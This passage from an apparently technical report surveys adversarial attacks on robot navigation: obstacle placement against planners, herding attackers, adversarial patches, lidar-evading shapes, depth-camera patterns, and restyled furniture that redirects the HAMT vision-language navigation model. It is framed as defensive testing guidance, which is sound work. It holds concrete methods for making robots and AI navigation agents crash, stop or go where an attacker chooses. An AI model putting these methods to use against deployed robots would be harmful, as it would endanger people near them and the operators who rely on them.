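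| Loco, BFGS | Cautious | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Cautious | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Cautious | 100% | 44% |

Most of the failed drones hit a fixed obstacle, and only 0 to 8% of trials ended in a collision with the attacker. An operator investigating a crash into a fixed obstacle could therefore mistake it for an accident. When the attacker instead moved in a random straight line, the drone reached its goal in 90% of trials, so the attacker's choice of position mattered. In a second, mostly empty space, collisions were rare, but the planners needed more steps to find a path.

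These results would differ on a warehouse robot. The simulation left out the drones' flight dynamics, and the attacker and target knew the map and each other's position exactly. The drones also flew the path their planner returned even when it was bad. A real robot usually has a separate check, such as an emergency stop or a safety filter that overrides dangerous commands, so many of these crashes would become stops. The test is still worth running, with stops and replanning time as the measures.

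The easiest remedy in the table is to raise the collision weight, which made success under attack about three to five times as frequent. Vemprala and Kapoor also suggest planners that choose from a set of ready-made motions, so that this attack has no optimiser to disrupt. The arc-scoring local planner described at the start of the report works this way, although another moving attacker, described below, did mislead a planner of the same type.

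The size of a planner's weak spots also matters. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi et al., 2023) searched for errors in the perceived scene that would make two driving planners fail in a simulator. It found such errors for both planners, but similar inputs did not cause failures. Someone with access to the robot's data could feed in exactly the right error, but someone who puts down a box can't control its measured position to the centimetre. If a box in one place makes the robot fail, the tester should shift it by 5 cm in each direction and run again. If the failure disappears, the bug is still worth fixing, but a visitor is unlikely to be able to exploit it.

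### Blocking every path, and hiding an obstacle

Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*, study two attacks that go beyond delay. In a planner-failure attack, small changes to the surroundings leave the planner unable to find any path. In a blind-spot attack, the attacker puts an obstacle where the sensors can't see it, for example behind another object. The planner then produces a path that is free of collisions as far as it can tell, and the path runs through the hidden obstacle. Szvoren and colleagues report that these attacks raised failures to as much as 95% and collisions to 90%. (Their reference list gives a different paper, by another Wu, so a reader who wants to check the figures should look for the title above.)

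Neither figure should go into a risk assessment for a delivery robot without a caveat. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on planning for robot arms. The arm must bring its hand to one exact pose, and the attacker queries the planner repeatedly while choosing where to put the obstacles. An arm on a table has far less room to go around obstacles than a cart in a warehouse.

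Tang and colleagues also reran the older planner-failure attack under conditions closer to real work, where the arm could grasp the object from any pose within a region. The planners succeeded in 40 to 75% of runs when the attack placed five 5 cm cubes, and in 73 to 99% when five cubes were placed at random. The attack was still more effective than random clutter, but its success rate was far below the 95% figure, probably largely because the goal was more tolerant.

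Their own method chooses where to put obstacles without running the planner. It samples 15,000 collision-free positions of the arm and divides the space around the arm into 2 cm cells. Each cell is scored by how often the arm passes through it, with more weight given to positions that have good freedom of movement and plenty of clearance. The program then places cubes one by one between the arm and its goal, putting each where it covers the highest total score not already covered by earlier cubes. No cube may be within 10 cm of the arm's starting position or the goal. Five cubes reduced the success rate to 0% for all three planners in all three scenes. After about 21 minutes of preparation for each type of robot, a new attack took 1.3 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes per task for the older method.

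The 0% means the planner found no path within 5 seconds. Planners of this kind try random movements, so they can't prove that no path exists, and some runs might have succeeded with a longer time limit. In trials with a physical arm, the planner still succeeded in some cases with one box, but with three or five it consistently ran out of time and returned an error, and the arm stopped safely. Two learned models that control the arm directly from images behaved worse. They slowed down near the cubes, drifted into them and then got stuck or swung back and forth.

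Attacking the robot's options rather than one chosen path should also work on floors. Someone who has only the floor plan can look for the cells that most trips cross. In the 7 by 7 grid, there are 49 combinations of a starting column below the wall and a goal column above it. The door in column 4 gives the shortest route for 33 of them, the door in column 7 for 6, and the two doors tie for the remaining 10. So the best place for a box is the door in column 4, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the robot is going. A tester can do the same on a real map by planning a few thousand trips between random rooms and counting how many cross each cell. The box tests should start at the busiest narrow cells.

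A tester can easily check a wheeled robot for blind spots by hand. A laser scanner that sweeps a level plane 20 cm above the floor doesn't detect an empty European pallet, which is about 14 cm high, or a table top at 75 cm. Many robots carry depth cameras to cover these gaps, but the cameras often face only forwards. The tester can drive the robot slowly past low, overhanging and very thin objects, on both sides and behind corners, and record which ones appear in the cost map and from what distance.

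### Harmless objects that make a cautious robot stop

A robot may also stop for an object that does not block its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems. Their attacker can add only ordinary things to the scene, such as a cardboard box beside the road, a parked bike or another car that obeys traffic rules.

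Apollo, for example, checks whether a lane is wide enough for the car. If a stationary object stands near either edge of the lane, the program moves that edge inwards to keep 0.4 m clear between car and object. If the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 m, it treats the lane as blocked. Suppose a lane is 2.8 m wide and two boxes stand just outside it, one touching each edge. The program subtracts 0.4 m on each side, gets 2.0 m, and stops the car, although the car would fit between the boxes with about 34 cm to spare on each side. Under this rule, two such boxes close any lane narrower than 2.91 m.

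The test program PlanFuzz searches for such situations automatically. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct, so the program needs a way to tell an overcautious stop from a sensible one. The researchers wrote rules of the form "if all the added objects are in these places, the car should keep its original decision", and PlanFuzz only puts objects where a rule applies. Any stop is then an error. Because the planner's output ("drive" or "stop") doesn't show whether a box nearly caused a stop, PlanFuzz also uses the planner's code to compute how far each decision was from flipping. For the lane check, this could be the number of centimetres by which the free width exceeds 2.11 m. PlanFuzz keeps the object positions that came closest to changing the decision and varies them further.

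PlanFuzz found nine such errors in three planners, and a manual check found no false alarms. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop. In simulations of whole drives, boxes or bikes entirely off the road made the car stop permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. In another case, the car gave up a lane change it needed because of a car behind it that was staying in its lane. These results are from 2022 and apply to the software versions current at the time.

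Something similar seems to have happened on real streets. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car called remote operators twice, which made things worse, and a crew had to drive out to it. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect a planning fault, though Waymo published no cause.

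Indoor robots can have the same weakness if their safety margin is a fixed limit. A robot 50 cm wide that requires 20 cm of free space on each side will not enter a gap under 90 cm, so one box against the frame of a 90 cm door will keep it out. A robot that uses Nav2's graded penalties for passing close to obstacles takes a detour if there is one and otherwise squeezes through. To find out which kind of robot a building has, a tester can place two boxes far apart on either side of the route and move them 5 cm closer together after each run until the robot no longer passes. If it stops at a gap much wider than itself, an attacker can block it with objects that a guard would not see as obstructing the way.

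Rules like those in PlanFuzz are also useful without the program. Before any test, an operator can write down a few situations in which the robot should keep going, such as "a chair against the wall that leaves 1.2 m free" or "a person standing still in a side room with the door open". Every stop in one of these situations is a finding, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the robot was just being careful.

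### An attacker who moves with the robot

Unlike a box left in place, a person or a second robot can react to what the target does and may be able to lead it somewhere. In *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) built an attacker that drives a robot to a chosen spot by acting as an obstacle. The attacker starts with no information about the robot's software or destination.

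The attacking robot first watches the target to estimate where its goal is. When nothing is in the way, the target drives straight towards its goal, so two or more straight stretches of its path from different places, extended forwards, cross near the goal. The attacker then approaches from various directions and notes when the target begins to turn, which gives the distance at which the target reacts to obstacles. After each approach, the attacker records the two robots' relative position and the target's next movement. It uses these pairs to fit a model that predicts the target's next movement for any position of the attacker.

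To herd the target, the attacker repeatedly considers the positions it can reach in the next moment, discards those too close to the target for safety or too far away to affect it, predicts how the target would react to each of the others, and chooses the one that brings the target nearest to the trap. A second version saves effort by standing still while the target keeps getting closer to the trap and moving only when the target starts to turn away. In one simulated case, this version moved in only 20 of 169 time steps, and the target travelled 6.6 m to the trap, compared with 5.5 m under constant pressure. The target in these simulations used an arc-scoring local planner.

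The researchers repeated the attack with real robots about 18 cm wide in a 5 by 3 m arena, where ceiling cameras tracked the attacker and the target. From about 200 observations, the attacker estimated the target's goal to within 8 cm and its reaction distance as 73 cm (the true value was 65 cm). The attacker's model predicted the target's direction of movement with an accuracy of 0.91. In the trials shown, the target ended up in the trap even with other obstacles in the arena. With the effort-saving version, the attacker was active for 44% of the time.

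The attack was easier because the attacker could drive twice as fast as the target, the target had no way to notice that anything was wrong, and coming within about 22 cm of the trap counted as reaching it. The paper shows individual trials but gives no success rate. If the target steers like a car, the attacker cannot force it into some traps. The target heads towards its goal, so the attacker has to push it towards the trap from the goal's side, and for some trap positions this becomes impossible partway there.

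In a building, the attacker's method would probably need changes. A delivery robot's route has turns, so its straight stretches point to the next corner rather than to its destination. In a narrow corridor there may be no room to get beside it. The attacker must also be faster than the robot. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s has about the same twofold advantage over a hospital cart moving at 0.7 m/s, but is slower than the 1.5 m/s warehouse carts. A sensible test would give a member of staff five minutes to get the robot into a particular side room without touching it or blocking its way completely, with success defined by the "reach" condition from the previous section.

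*White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots* (Rano and Christensen, 2023) compares an attacking robot that knows the target robot's software with one that doesn't. The white-box attack uses one set of equations of motion for both robots to compute a series of movements in advance, which the attacker carries out without observing the target. The black-box attacker uses reinforcement learning to learn how to respond to what the target does. Both methods found attacks that worked. The precomputed attack presumably fails if the target starts a little to one side or runs late, because the attacker can't correct its movements. A manufacturer can still use it to find weak spots quickly, while the learned attack is closer to what an outsider might do.

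### Robots that learned to move among people

Some newer robots learn in simulation how to move through a crowd, and their developers usually test them against pedestrians who aren't trying to block them. *TASC* (2026) trains a service robot in this way. The robot reached its goal in 93% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 89% with 7 and 79% with 10, and collided with a pedestrian in 4.5%, 8.6% and 17.4% of runs respectively.

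Those figures are the baseline for any attack test. If an attacker walks up to this robot in a crowd of ten and the robot fails in a quarter of runs, the attack accounts for only a few percentage points, since the robot fails in about a fifth of runs anyway. A tester who adds an attacker to a crowd of seven should compare the result with a crowd of eight ordinary pedestrians, or the effect of the extra person will be mistaken for the effect of the attack.

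A second version of the policy, trained only with seven pedestrians, hit people less often but ran into walls more often when the crowd was small (6.0% instead of 1.9% of runs with five pedestrians). The researchers trained this version only once, so the difference is only indicative, but it suggests that a tester who counts only collisions with people could rate the wrong robot as safer.

An attacker can also create conditions the robot never met in training. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) trained robots among 11 to 16 pedestrians on a 3 by 3 m floor, then tested them with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. A few people standing close around a robot reach that density even if the rest of the hall is not crowded. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) varies the pedestrians' behaviour instead of their number. In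 its simulations, the robot's success improved as the researchers accounted for uncertainty about the pedestrians in more parts of the system, from the training to the model to the reward. Unpredictable pedestrians are a useful test, but they expose the robot's weaknesses only by chance, while an attacker can search for those weaknesses.

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the cars around a simulated self-driving car to make it fail, and its performance dropped. They then trained the self-driving car against these cars to make it more robust.

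Such retraining has a known limit, which *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), an article on AIhub, demonstrates with simulated physical contests between two players. One player's movements alone were enough to defeat the other's learned policy. The researchers trained the loser for another 20 million time steps, half of the rounds against that attacker and half against a normal opponent. It learned to withstand the attacker and lost little of its ordinary skill. But when the researchers ran the attack method again, they found a new attacker that won by tripping the player, whereas the first had only flailed about. The new attack was more direct, so the player had probably become harder to beat. Testers of a robot that learned to navigate crowds therefore have to train a new attacker after every update, because passing the old test shows only that the robot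 can deal with the old attacker.

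## Testing object recognition against patches and altered objects

A poster on a wall can mislead only the networks that interpret the camera images. It barely changes the laser readings, the cost map or the planned route, so tests with boxes would not reveal its effect. The effect is most direct in object-goal navigation, where the robot has to find a named kind of object, such as a plant or a toilet, in an unfamiliar building. If the network misses the plant, the robot drives past it and keeps searching. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that research on attacks against navigating robots is still limited, and much of it has been done only in simulation.

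### Retextured rooms and patterned camera images

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on agents that moved through simulated houses to answer questions such as which room the chessboard was in. The attack program finds the three recent views that contributed most to the agent's answer, then changes the surface colours of all the objects visible in them, including the sofa and the laptop near the chessboard. It uses a differentiable renderer to calculate the direction of each change, and it changes no pixel by more than 32 of 255 brightness levels.

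For targets 10 steps away, correct answers fell from 50.2% to 6.2%. The effect on movement depended on the length of the trip. When the target was 50 steps away, textures computed to make the agent stop early left it 5.58 m from the target, compared with 3.82 m without them. The textures had almost no effect on 10-step trips, but even without them the agent ended only 10 cm closer to the target than it had started.

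The attack was weaker when the researchers drew the same rooms with the simulator's original renderer. They attributed this to image compression and small differences in rendering. A real room differs from both renderers' images by much more, so the result is weak evidence about real furniture, but it is a reason to test the objects around a target as well as the target itself.

Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Attack*, left the rooms alone and added one fixed pattern to every camera frame. Their robots had to drive to given coordinates. A pattern that changes the robot's path also changes what the robot sees next, so the program runs the robot with the current pattern, records the trips, adjusts the pattern and repeats. It looks for the pattern $\delta$ that solves:

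$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid s_t + \delta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the true image at step $t$, $\pi$ is the learned policy that chooses the robot's action $a_t$, and $R$ is the reward for getting closer to the goal. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\epsilon$ limits the strength of the pattern. In one collection of scanned buildings, the pattern lowered the success rate from 83% to 1% with a colour camera and from 92% to 5% with a depth camera. A simpler pattern, computed as if the frames were unrelated, lowered the rates to 5% and 44%, respectively.

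This is a digital perturbation, though Ying and colleagues suggest putting a sticker on the sensor in practice. That might work roughly for a colour camera, but a sticker could hardly add a chosen distance to each pixel of a depth image. They also didn't test a random pattern of the same strength, which might have caused some of the same loss. The method is still useful for testing the network on its own. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) applies the same few pixel changes across camera images, in a simulator and on a physical robot, and checks whether the robot leaves its track.

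### Computing a patch for the object the robot seeks

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024, revised August 2025), Chen, Tu and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the camera and doesn't want to repaint furniture, and who instead sticks one partly transparent patch on the object the robot is looking for. The attack is white-box and uses the weights of Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines and labels objects in an image.

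The program first places virtual cameras on circles of different sizes around the object, all facing it, and runs the network on each picture. It keeps only the viewpoints where the network recognises the object with enough confidence, because an attack is pointless where recognition already fails. For a TV monitor, the researchers used 20 viewpoints to compute the patch and another 100 to test it.

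Next, a differentiable renderer draws the object with the patch from each viewpoint, and the program computes the network's loss on those pictures. It looks for the patch $P$ that gives:

$$\max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \in V}\Big[ L\big(f(\mathcal{R}(S, P; \ell, v)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{label}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{box}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{region}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{place}}$$

In the first line, $\mathcal{R}$ is the renderer, $S$ the scene, $\ell$ the lighting, $v$ one of the chosen viewpoints $V$, $f$ the network and $y$ the correct output. In the second, $L_{\text{label}}$ grows when the network mislabels the object, and $L_{\text{box}}$ grows when it misplaces the box around it. The last two terms apply to an earlier stage of the network, which proposes regions that may contain an object. $L_{\text{region}}$ grows when this stage mistakes the object for background, and $L_{\text{place}}$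 grows when it misplaces the region. The weights make the attack focus mainly on the label.

The program then adjusts the patch's colours in 100 rounds of small steps to raise the loss. After that, it adjusts the opacity of each point in the same way to make the patch less noticeable. Chen and colleagues separate the two stages because changes to colour and opacity can conflict when computed together.

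The network missed the monitor in 19.01% of the test views without a patch and in 98.35% with the finished patch. (These figures fit 121 views better than the stated 100, as the section on success rates explains.) A patch with random colours gave a miss rate of 29.75%, so some of the effect comes from covering part of the monitor. A patch computed from a single viewpoint gave 74.38%, and one computed from 20 viewpoints but without the opacity stage gave 89.26%. Too much transparency makes the attack ineffective. With the computed colours at a fixed opacity of 20%, the miss rate was 22.31%, barely more than with no patch.

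### From single views to whole trips

For the navigation tests, Chen and colleagues chose one simulated building for each kind of object and started the robot from random positions. They compared their patch with a version of the 2020 method that repaints the whole object. The table gives success rate (SR) and success weighted by path length (SPL) in per cent.

| Object sought | SR, no attack | SR, object repainted | SR, patch | SPL, no attack | SPL, patch |
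|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 100.00 | 100.00 | 60.00 | 63.03 | 14.81 |
| Plant | 93.75 | 37.50 | 62.50 | 26.60 | 7.98 |
| Bed | 94.11 | 94.11 | 94.11 | 55.83 | 46.44 |
| Chair | 100.00 | 100.00 | 83.33 | 65.18 | 47.12 |
| Sofa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 78.57 | 57.28 | 42.19 |
| Toilet | 81.25 | 75.00 | 56.25 | 43.32 | 27.42 |
| Average | 94.85 | 84.44 | 72.46 | 51.87 | 30.99 |

The patch reduced average success by 22 percentage points. The robot still found the bed as often as before, but it took a longer route. A bed is large, so the patch probably left enough of it in view. Each object was tested in only one building, so some of the differences between objects may also come from the buildings.

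The network missed the repainted monitor in 85.12% of views, yet the robot still found it on every trip, because a moving robot gets many chances to recognise an object. If it gets 20 views, each failing independently with a probability of 85%, all 20 fail only about 4% of the time. If the probability is 98.35%, all 20 fail about 72% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, because neighbouring views resemble each other, so these figures only illustrate why a small improvement in the attack near 100% can matter more than a large one at lower failure rates.

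The two sets of results also differ in rendering. The researchers computed the patch with one renderer and ran the trips in another, the Habitat simulator, which can't draw transparent materials. The patch looks more conspicuous in Habitat, and different again in a third renderer, Blender. The researchers ran no physical experiment, so nobody knows which of these a printed patch would resemble. They propose printing it on transparent film with a laser printer, but ordinary laser printers have no white toner, so most of the colours would probably disappear on a dark TV screen. A tester would need white ink or an opaque sheet to try the monitor patch, and would then be testing a different patch.

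The closest physical evidence comes from robot arms. *Beyond the Patch* computed textures in simulation under varied lighting, which a tester should also do, and transferred them to real cubes and cylinders. The textures misled a real arm, though lighting, shadows and print quality made them slightly less effective.

Lighting can also cause failures without any patch. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) changed the brightness of room lights in simulation while two newer navigation models, SPOC and FLaRe, did household tasks. Random brightness had an attack success rate of 12 to 75%, depending on the model and the task. Brightness computed for the attack reached 47 to 100%, and computed textures on objects reached 38 to 88%. For some combinations of model and task, then, someone could often cause failures just by changing the room lights, so a patch test under one fixed light level is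 weak evidence of robustness.

### Shapes that laser detection misses

A printed pattern hardly affects a lidar, so researchers working on self-driving cars changed the shapes of objects instead. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Apollo's recognition software missed a 3D-printed object in all 36 laser scans from a passing car, but it also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 scans. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) describes a shape that hides a whole car from detection software when placed on the car's roof.

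Car makers usually rely on combining lidar and cameras, on the assumption that an attacker can't fool both at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this by changing an object's shape, which affects both the laser points and the camera image. They took a computer model of a traffic cone, a bench or a toy car and moved each point of its surface by up to 2 cm along each axis. The lidar software sorts laser points into cells, and this step prevents the attack program from calculating which changes would improve the shape, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

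An attack counted as a success only when the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so that no rule for combining their outputs could recover it. In 100 recorded road scenes, with the object drawn in 7 m ahead, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time for every kind of object and every time for the cone. Both networks missed cones with random dents of similar size in only 8% of scenes. The attack assumes full knowledge of the networks, but a toy car designed to fool one pair of networks also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

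The physical tests were smaller. In scans taken from a real car, the lidar software detected a printed 75 cm cube in 1 of 108 scans and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. To test camera and lidar together, the researchers built a model road at 1:6.67 scale, where both networks failed to detect the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

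Later attacks need less equipment or fool more sensors. *OBJVanish* (2025) searches for combinations of a person, a pose and everyday objects that lidar networks fail to detect, and confirms them with real sensors. The attacker picks the objects from a prepared collection and doesn't have to print anything. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes another project in which a single object fooled lidar, camera and radar.

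These shapes would have much less effect on many indoor robots. The altered cone still reflects laser pulses, and only the network fails to report it. A robot that writes raw laser readings into its cost map, as Nav2 does, still treats the cone as an obstacle. The attack matters if the planner avoids only recognised objects, or if the robot has to recognise people to keep a larger distance from them. Testers can ask the manufacturer which of these applies, or put a shape the network doesn't know in front of the robot and look at the cost map.

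Mirrors are more dangerous because they remove the laser readings themselves. Yahia and colleagues hid their traffic cone with a 60 by 40 cm mirror outdoors, where the deflected pulses can disappear into the sky. Indoors, the pulses usually hit a wall and produce a phantom point. If the mirror is 2 m from the robot and the wall is 5 m from the mirror, the software marks the cells up to 7 m as free, including those that contain the mirror and whatever is behind it. The filter by Bouferroum and colleagues removes 96% of such phantom points from car data, but it doesn't bring back the box that the mirror hides.

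### False distances from cameras

Patterns can also mislead the depth cameras that cover a laser scanner's blind spots. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a near surface shifts more between their images than a distant one:

$$z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

Here $z$ is the distance to the surface, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $d$ the shift in pixels. With $f = 600$ and $B = 5$ cm, a surface at 1 m shifts by 30 pixels. If it carries a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 pixels (1.5 m) and 10 pixels (3 m) match just as well. The software may pick either of these shifts and place the surface too far away.

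Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *DepthVanish* that a patch with a simple repeating pattern hardly fools modern stereo networks. One network estimated the distance to such a patch as 7.1 m when it was 7 m away. When the researchers left regular gaps between the repeated elements, the estimate rose to 14.1 m. They then optimised the pattern and the gaps together, aiming for zero shift between the two camera images, which corresponds to infinite distance. In recorded street scenes, one network placed over 92% of the patch's pixels much too far away.

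The patch measured 0.89 by 1.26 m, slightly more than an A0 sheet, and in most tests stood 5 m from the camera. A printed copy on a white board still fooled the networks, but less strongly, partly because the researchers took the left and right pictures one after the other with a phone. They also tried the patch on an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, and the camera's depth images show the disturbance from several angles. They give no error figures for this test, so a tester can't work out from it how far away a robot with this camera would place the patch.

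An attacker may not need the network's weights. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) considers one attacker who buys the same product and queries it, and another who computes the patch on a different model and hopes it will also work on the target network.

Other robots estimate distance from a single image, using a network that has learned how distance relates to size, position and shading. A patch can cause errors in these estimates far beyond its own edges. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues covered a ninth of a car with a patch and changed the estimated distance across 98% of the car, by 18 m on average. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) shows that a patch on the rear of a real moving car made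 a hole in the estimated distances. The same project trained a network that no longer made this error.

Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, used a projector instead of a printed pattern. Their program projects a pattern onto a real object, evaluates the result and tries improved variants, using the real projector, camera and room instead of a simulation. Parts of the object disappeared from the distance estimate. The method needs many trials on site, which someone in a busy corridor is unlikely to be able to run.

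An attacker can also make a robot detect an obstacle that isn't there. *DoubleStar* (2021) did this by aiming light beams at stereo cameras, including those on a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. This is signal injection because the light goes into the lenses.

Some indoor robots navigate with a network that marks which part of the image is free floor, rather than estimating distances. *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models* (2024) trains such networks to withstand adversarial images. A robot may hit an obstacle that the network marks as floor, whereas the opposite error makes it lose time.

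### Tests on flying robots

*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a palm-sized drone that follows a person by using a neural network to estimate where they are. A second drone carried two printed patches, one on each side. A program used the network's weights to jointly compute the patches and the positions at which each one makes the network report a chosen location for the person. By flying to those positions and turning to show one side or the other, the attacking drone led its target away in real flights.

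In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tested the umbrella attack mentioned earlier on drone products whose software they didn't know. A drone that follows a person draws a box around them in each image and flies closer when the box shrinks. The umbrella's pattern makes the software draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches. The researchers designed the pattern so that the box shrinks further as the drone gets nearer and its camera picks up more detail.

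The researchers tested this design on a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of its network. It brought the drone within 0.5 m in every test, and a pattern without it never did. For safety, though, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. Ten flights with each of three commercial drones give a better idea of the risk. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of flights and the HoverAir in 80%, both starting from about 2 m. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting from 12 m, came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never crashed. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these products. Warehouse carts that follow a worker could have the same weakness if they judge distance from the size of a box in the image, though a lidar would probably stop them before contact.

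### Testing a wheeled robot with printed sheets

An operator can test the warehouse carts against the delivery driver's A0 poster by hanging three sheets in turn in the same place, one blank, one with random colours and one with the computed pattern. The cart drives past each sheet at normal speed, several times and under at least two levels of light. For every camera frame, the operator records whether the network detected the pallet, and separately whether the cart kept its distance. Only a difference between the results for the random and computed sheets is evidence that the pattern itself works. If the random sheet also makes the network miss the pallet, an ordinary poster can be a problem, and the driver doesn't need the public model to make one.

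Robots that search for objects need complete trips from many starting points, because a high failure rate on single images may cost them nothing.

Depth errors are easier to test for. The operator parks the robot 1, 2 and 3 m from a plain wall, a glass door, a mirror and a sheet with a repeating pattern, measures each distance with a tape and compares it with the distance in the cost map. The robot may drive into any surface that the map shows as farther away than the measured distance, even if nobody has attacked it.

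## Testing robots that follow instructions in ordinary language

A robot that follows directions such as "go past the sofa and wait at the second door" can recognise the sofa and the door correctly and still end up in the wrong place, because it also has to work out how much of the route it has covered and which move comes next. An attacker can try to influence its choice of move.

### How a run works

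Many experiments reduce the building to a graph. The nodes are viewpoints where the robot can stand, and lines connect the viewpoints it can move between. At each viewpoint the robot sees a panorama made up of 36 images and chooses either a neighbouring viewpoint or STOP:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, N(v_t) \cup \{\text{STOP}\}} \pi\big(a \mid I,\; v_0, \dots, v_t,\; o_0, \dots, o_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is the instruction, $v_0$ to $v_t$ are the viewpoints visited so far, $o_0$ to $o_t$ are the panoramas seen there, and $N(v_t)$ is the set of neighbouring viewpoints. The model $\pi$ gives every option a probability, and the robot takes the most probable one. STOP ends the run wherever the robot is. A run succeeds if it ends within 3 m of the goal.

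Room-to-Room (R2R) is a collection of nearly 22,000 such runs in 90 scanned buildings. Its instructions average 29 words and its routes 5 moves. Room-across-Room (RxR) is multilingual, and its instructions average 78 words and its routes 8 moves. HAMT, a widely used model for both, combines the instruction, the current panorama and a memory of earlier panoramas. A robot on a graph can't collide with anything or get stuck, so these tests measure only its choices.

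### One restyled object

The attack by Yang and colleagues recolours a single piece of furniture so that any robot passing it stops or takes a route the attacker chooses, whatever its instruction. The attacker has HAMT's weights, a textured 3D model of the building, and a set of instructions and routes that pass the object.

The attacker first picks the viewpoint next to the object and a route from there to some other place, ending in STOP. For one instruction, the program computes this loss:

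$$\ell = -\sum_{t=0}^{L+1} \ln \pi\big(\hat v_t \mid I,\; \tau,\; \hat v_0, \dots, \hat v_{t-1},\; o\big)$$

The viewpoints $\hat v_0$ to $\hat v_L$ form the attacker's route, and $\hat v_{L+1}$ is STOP. The robot took the path $\tau$ to reach the object, and $o$ is everything it has seen up to that step. The loss is low only if the model gives a high probability to every move on the attacker's route and to the STOP at its end. To stop the robot on the spot, the attacker leaves the route empty, so only the STOP remains.

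A differentiable renderer then computes how each colour on the object affects the loss, and the program adjusts the colours, using 16 runs at a time for 300 rounds. Athalye and colleagues averaged over viewing conditions so that their turtle would work from many angles. This program averages over instructions and earlier paths to find colours that work for many of them. The robot reached the attacker's destination in 19% of new runs when the program used all three instructions that R2R provides for each route, and in 13% when it used only one.

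Rendering in a form that allows this computation takes a lot of memory, so the program does it for only three steps: the viewpoint next to the object and the next two on the attacker's route, where the object is probably still in view. At each step, it renders only the images that contain the object. The robot reached the attacker's destination in 4% of runs when the program rendered one step, 12% with two and 19% with three.

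The attack can change each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels. This is more than twice the 32 levels allowed in the 2020 attack on question-answering agents, and a person would probably notice that the sofa looks odd. But with a limit of 0.1 (26 levels), the robot still went to the attacker's destination in 16% of runs, so an attack that is harder to notice succeeds only slightly less often.

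### Testing on instructions the attack had not used

An attacker may not know what the robot's next user will say, so an attack needs to work for instructions other than those used to compute it. To test this, the researchers used R2R's separate set of test runs, which take place in the same buildings as the training runs but have different instructions and routes. For each test run, they looked for a viewpoint on the route that at least five training runs also passed, and where a chair, cabinet, table, plant, sofa or TV monitor filled at least 40% of one of the 36 images. They discarded any training run that reached this viewpoint by the same path as the test run, computed the attack from the others, and tried it on the test run. This method gave 273 test cases in R2R and 254 in RxR.

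The table gives the results in per cent. The last row comes from a separate attack that aims only to stop the robot.

| Outcome in the test runs | R2R, normal object | R2R, restyled object | RxR, normal object | RxR, restyled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ended at its own goal | 82.42 | 53.85 | 59.06 | 25.59 |
| Robot ended at the attacker's destination | 3.66 | 21.61 | 5.51 | 20.47 |
| Robot passed the attacker's destination at some point | 11.36 | 38.46 | 35.43 | 78.74 |
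| Robot stopped as soon as it reached the object | 0.98 | 75.98 | 14.17 | 25.20 |

The paper's summary gives 75% for stopping and 20% for arriving at the attacker's destination. The robot still ended at its own goal in 147 of the 273 R2R cases, at the attacker's destination in 59, and at neither in about 67. Counting only arrivals at the attacker's destination would miss more than half of the failed trips.

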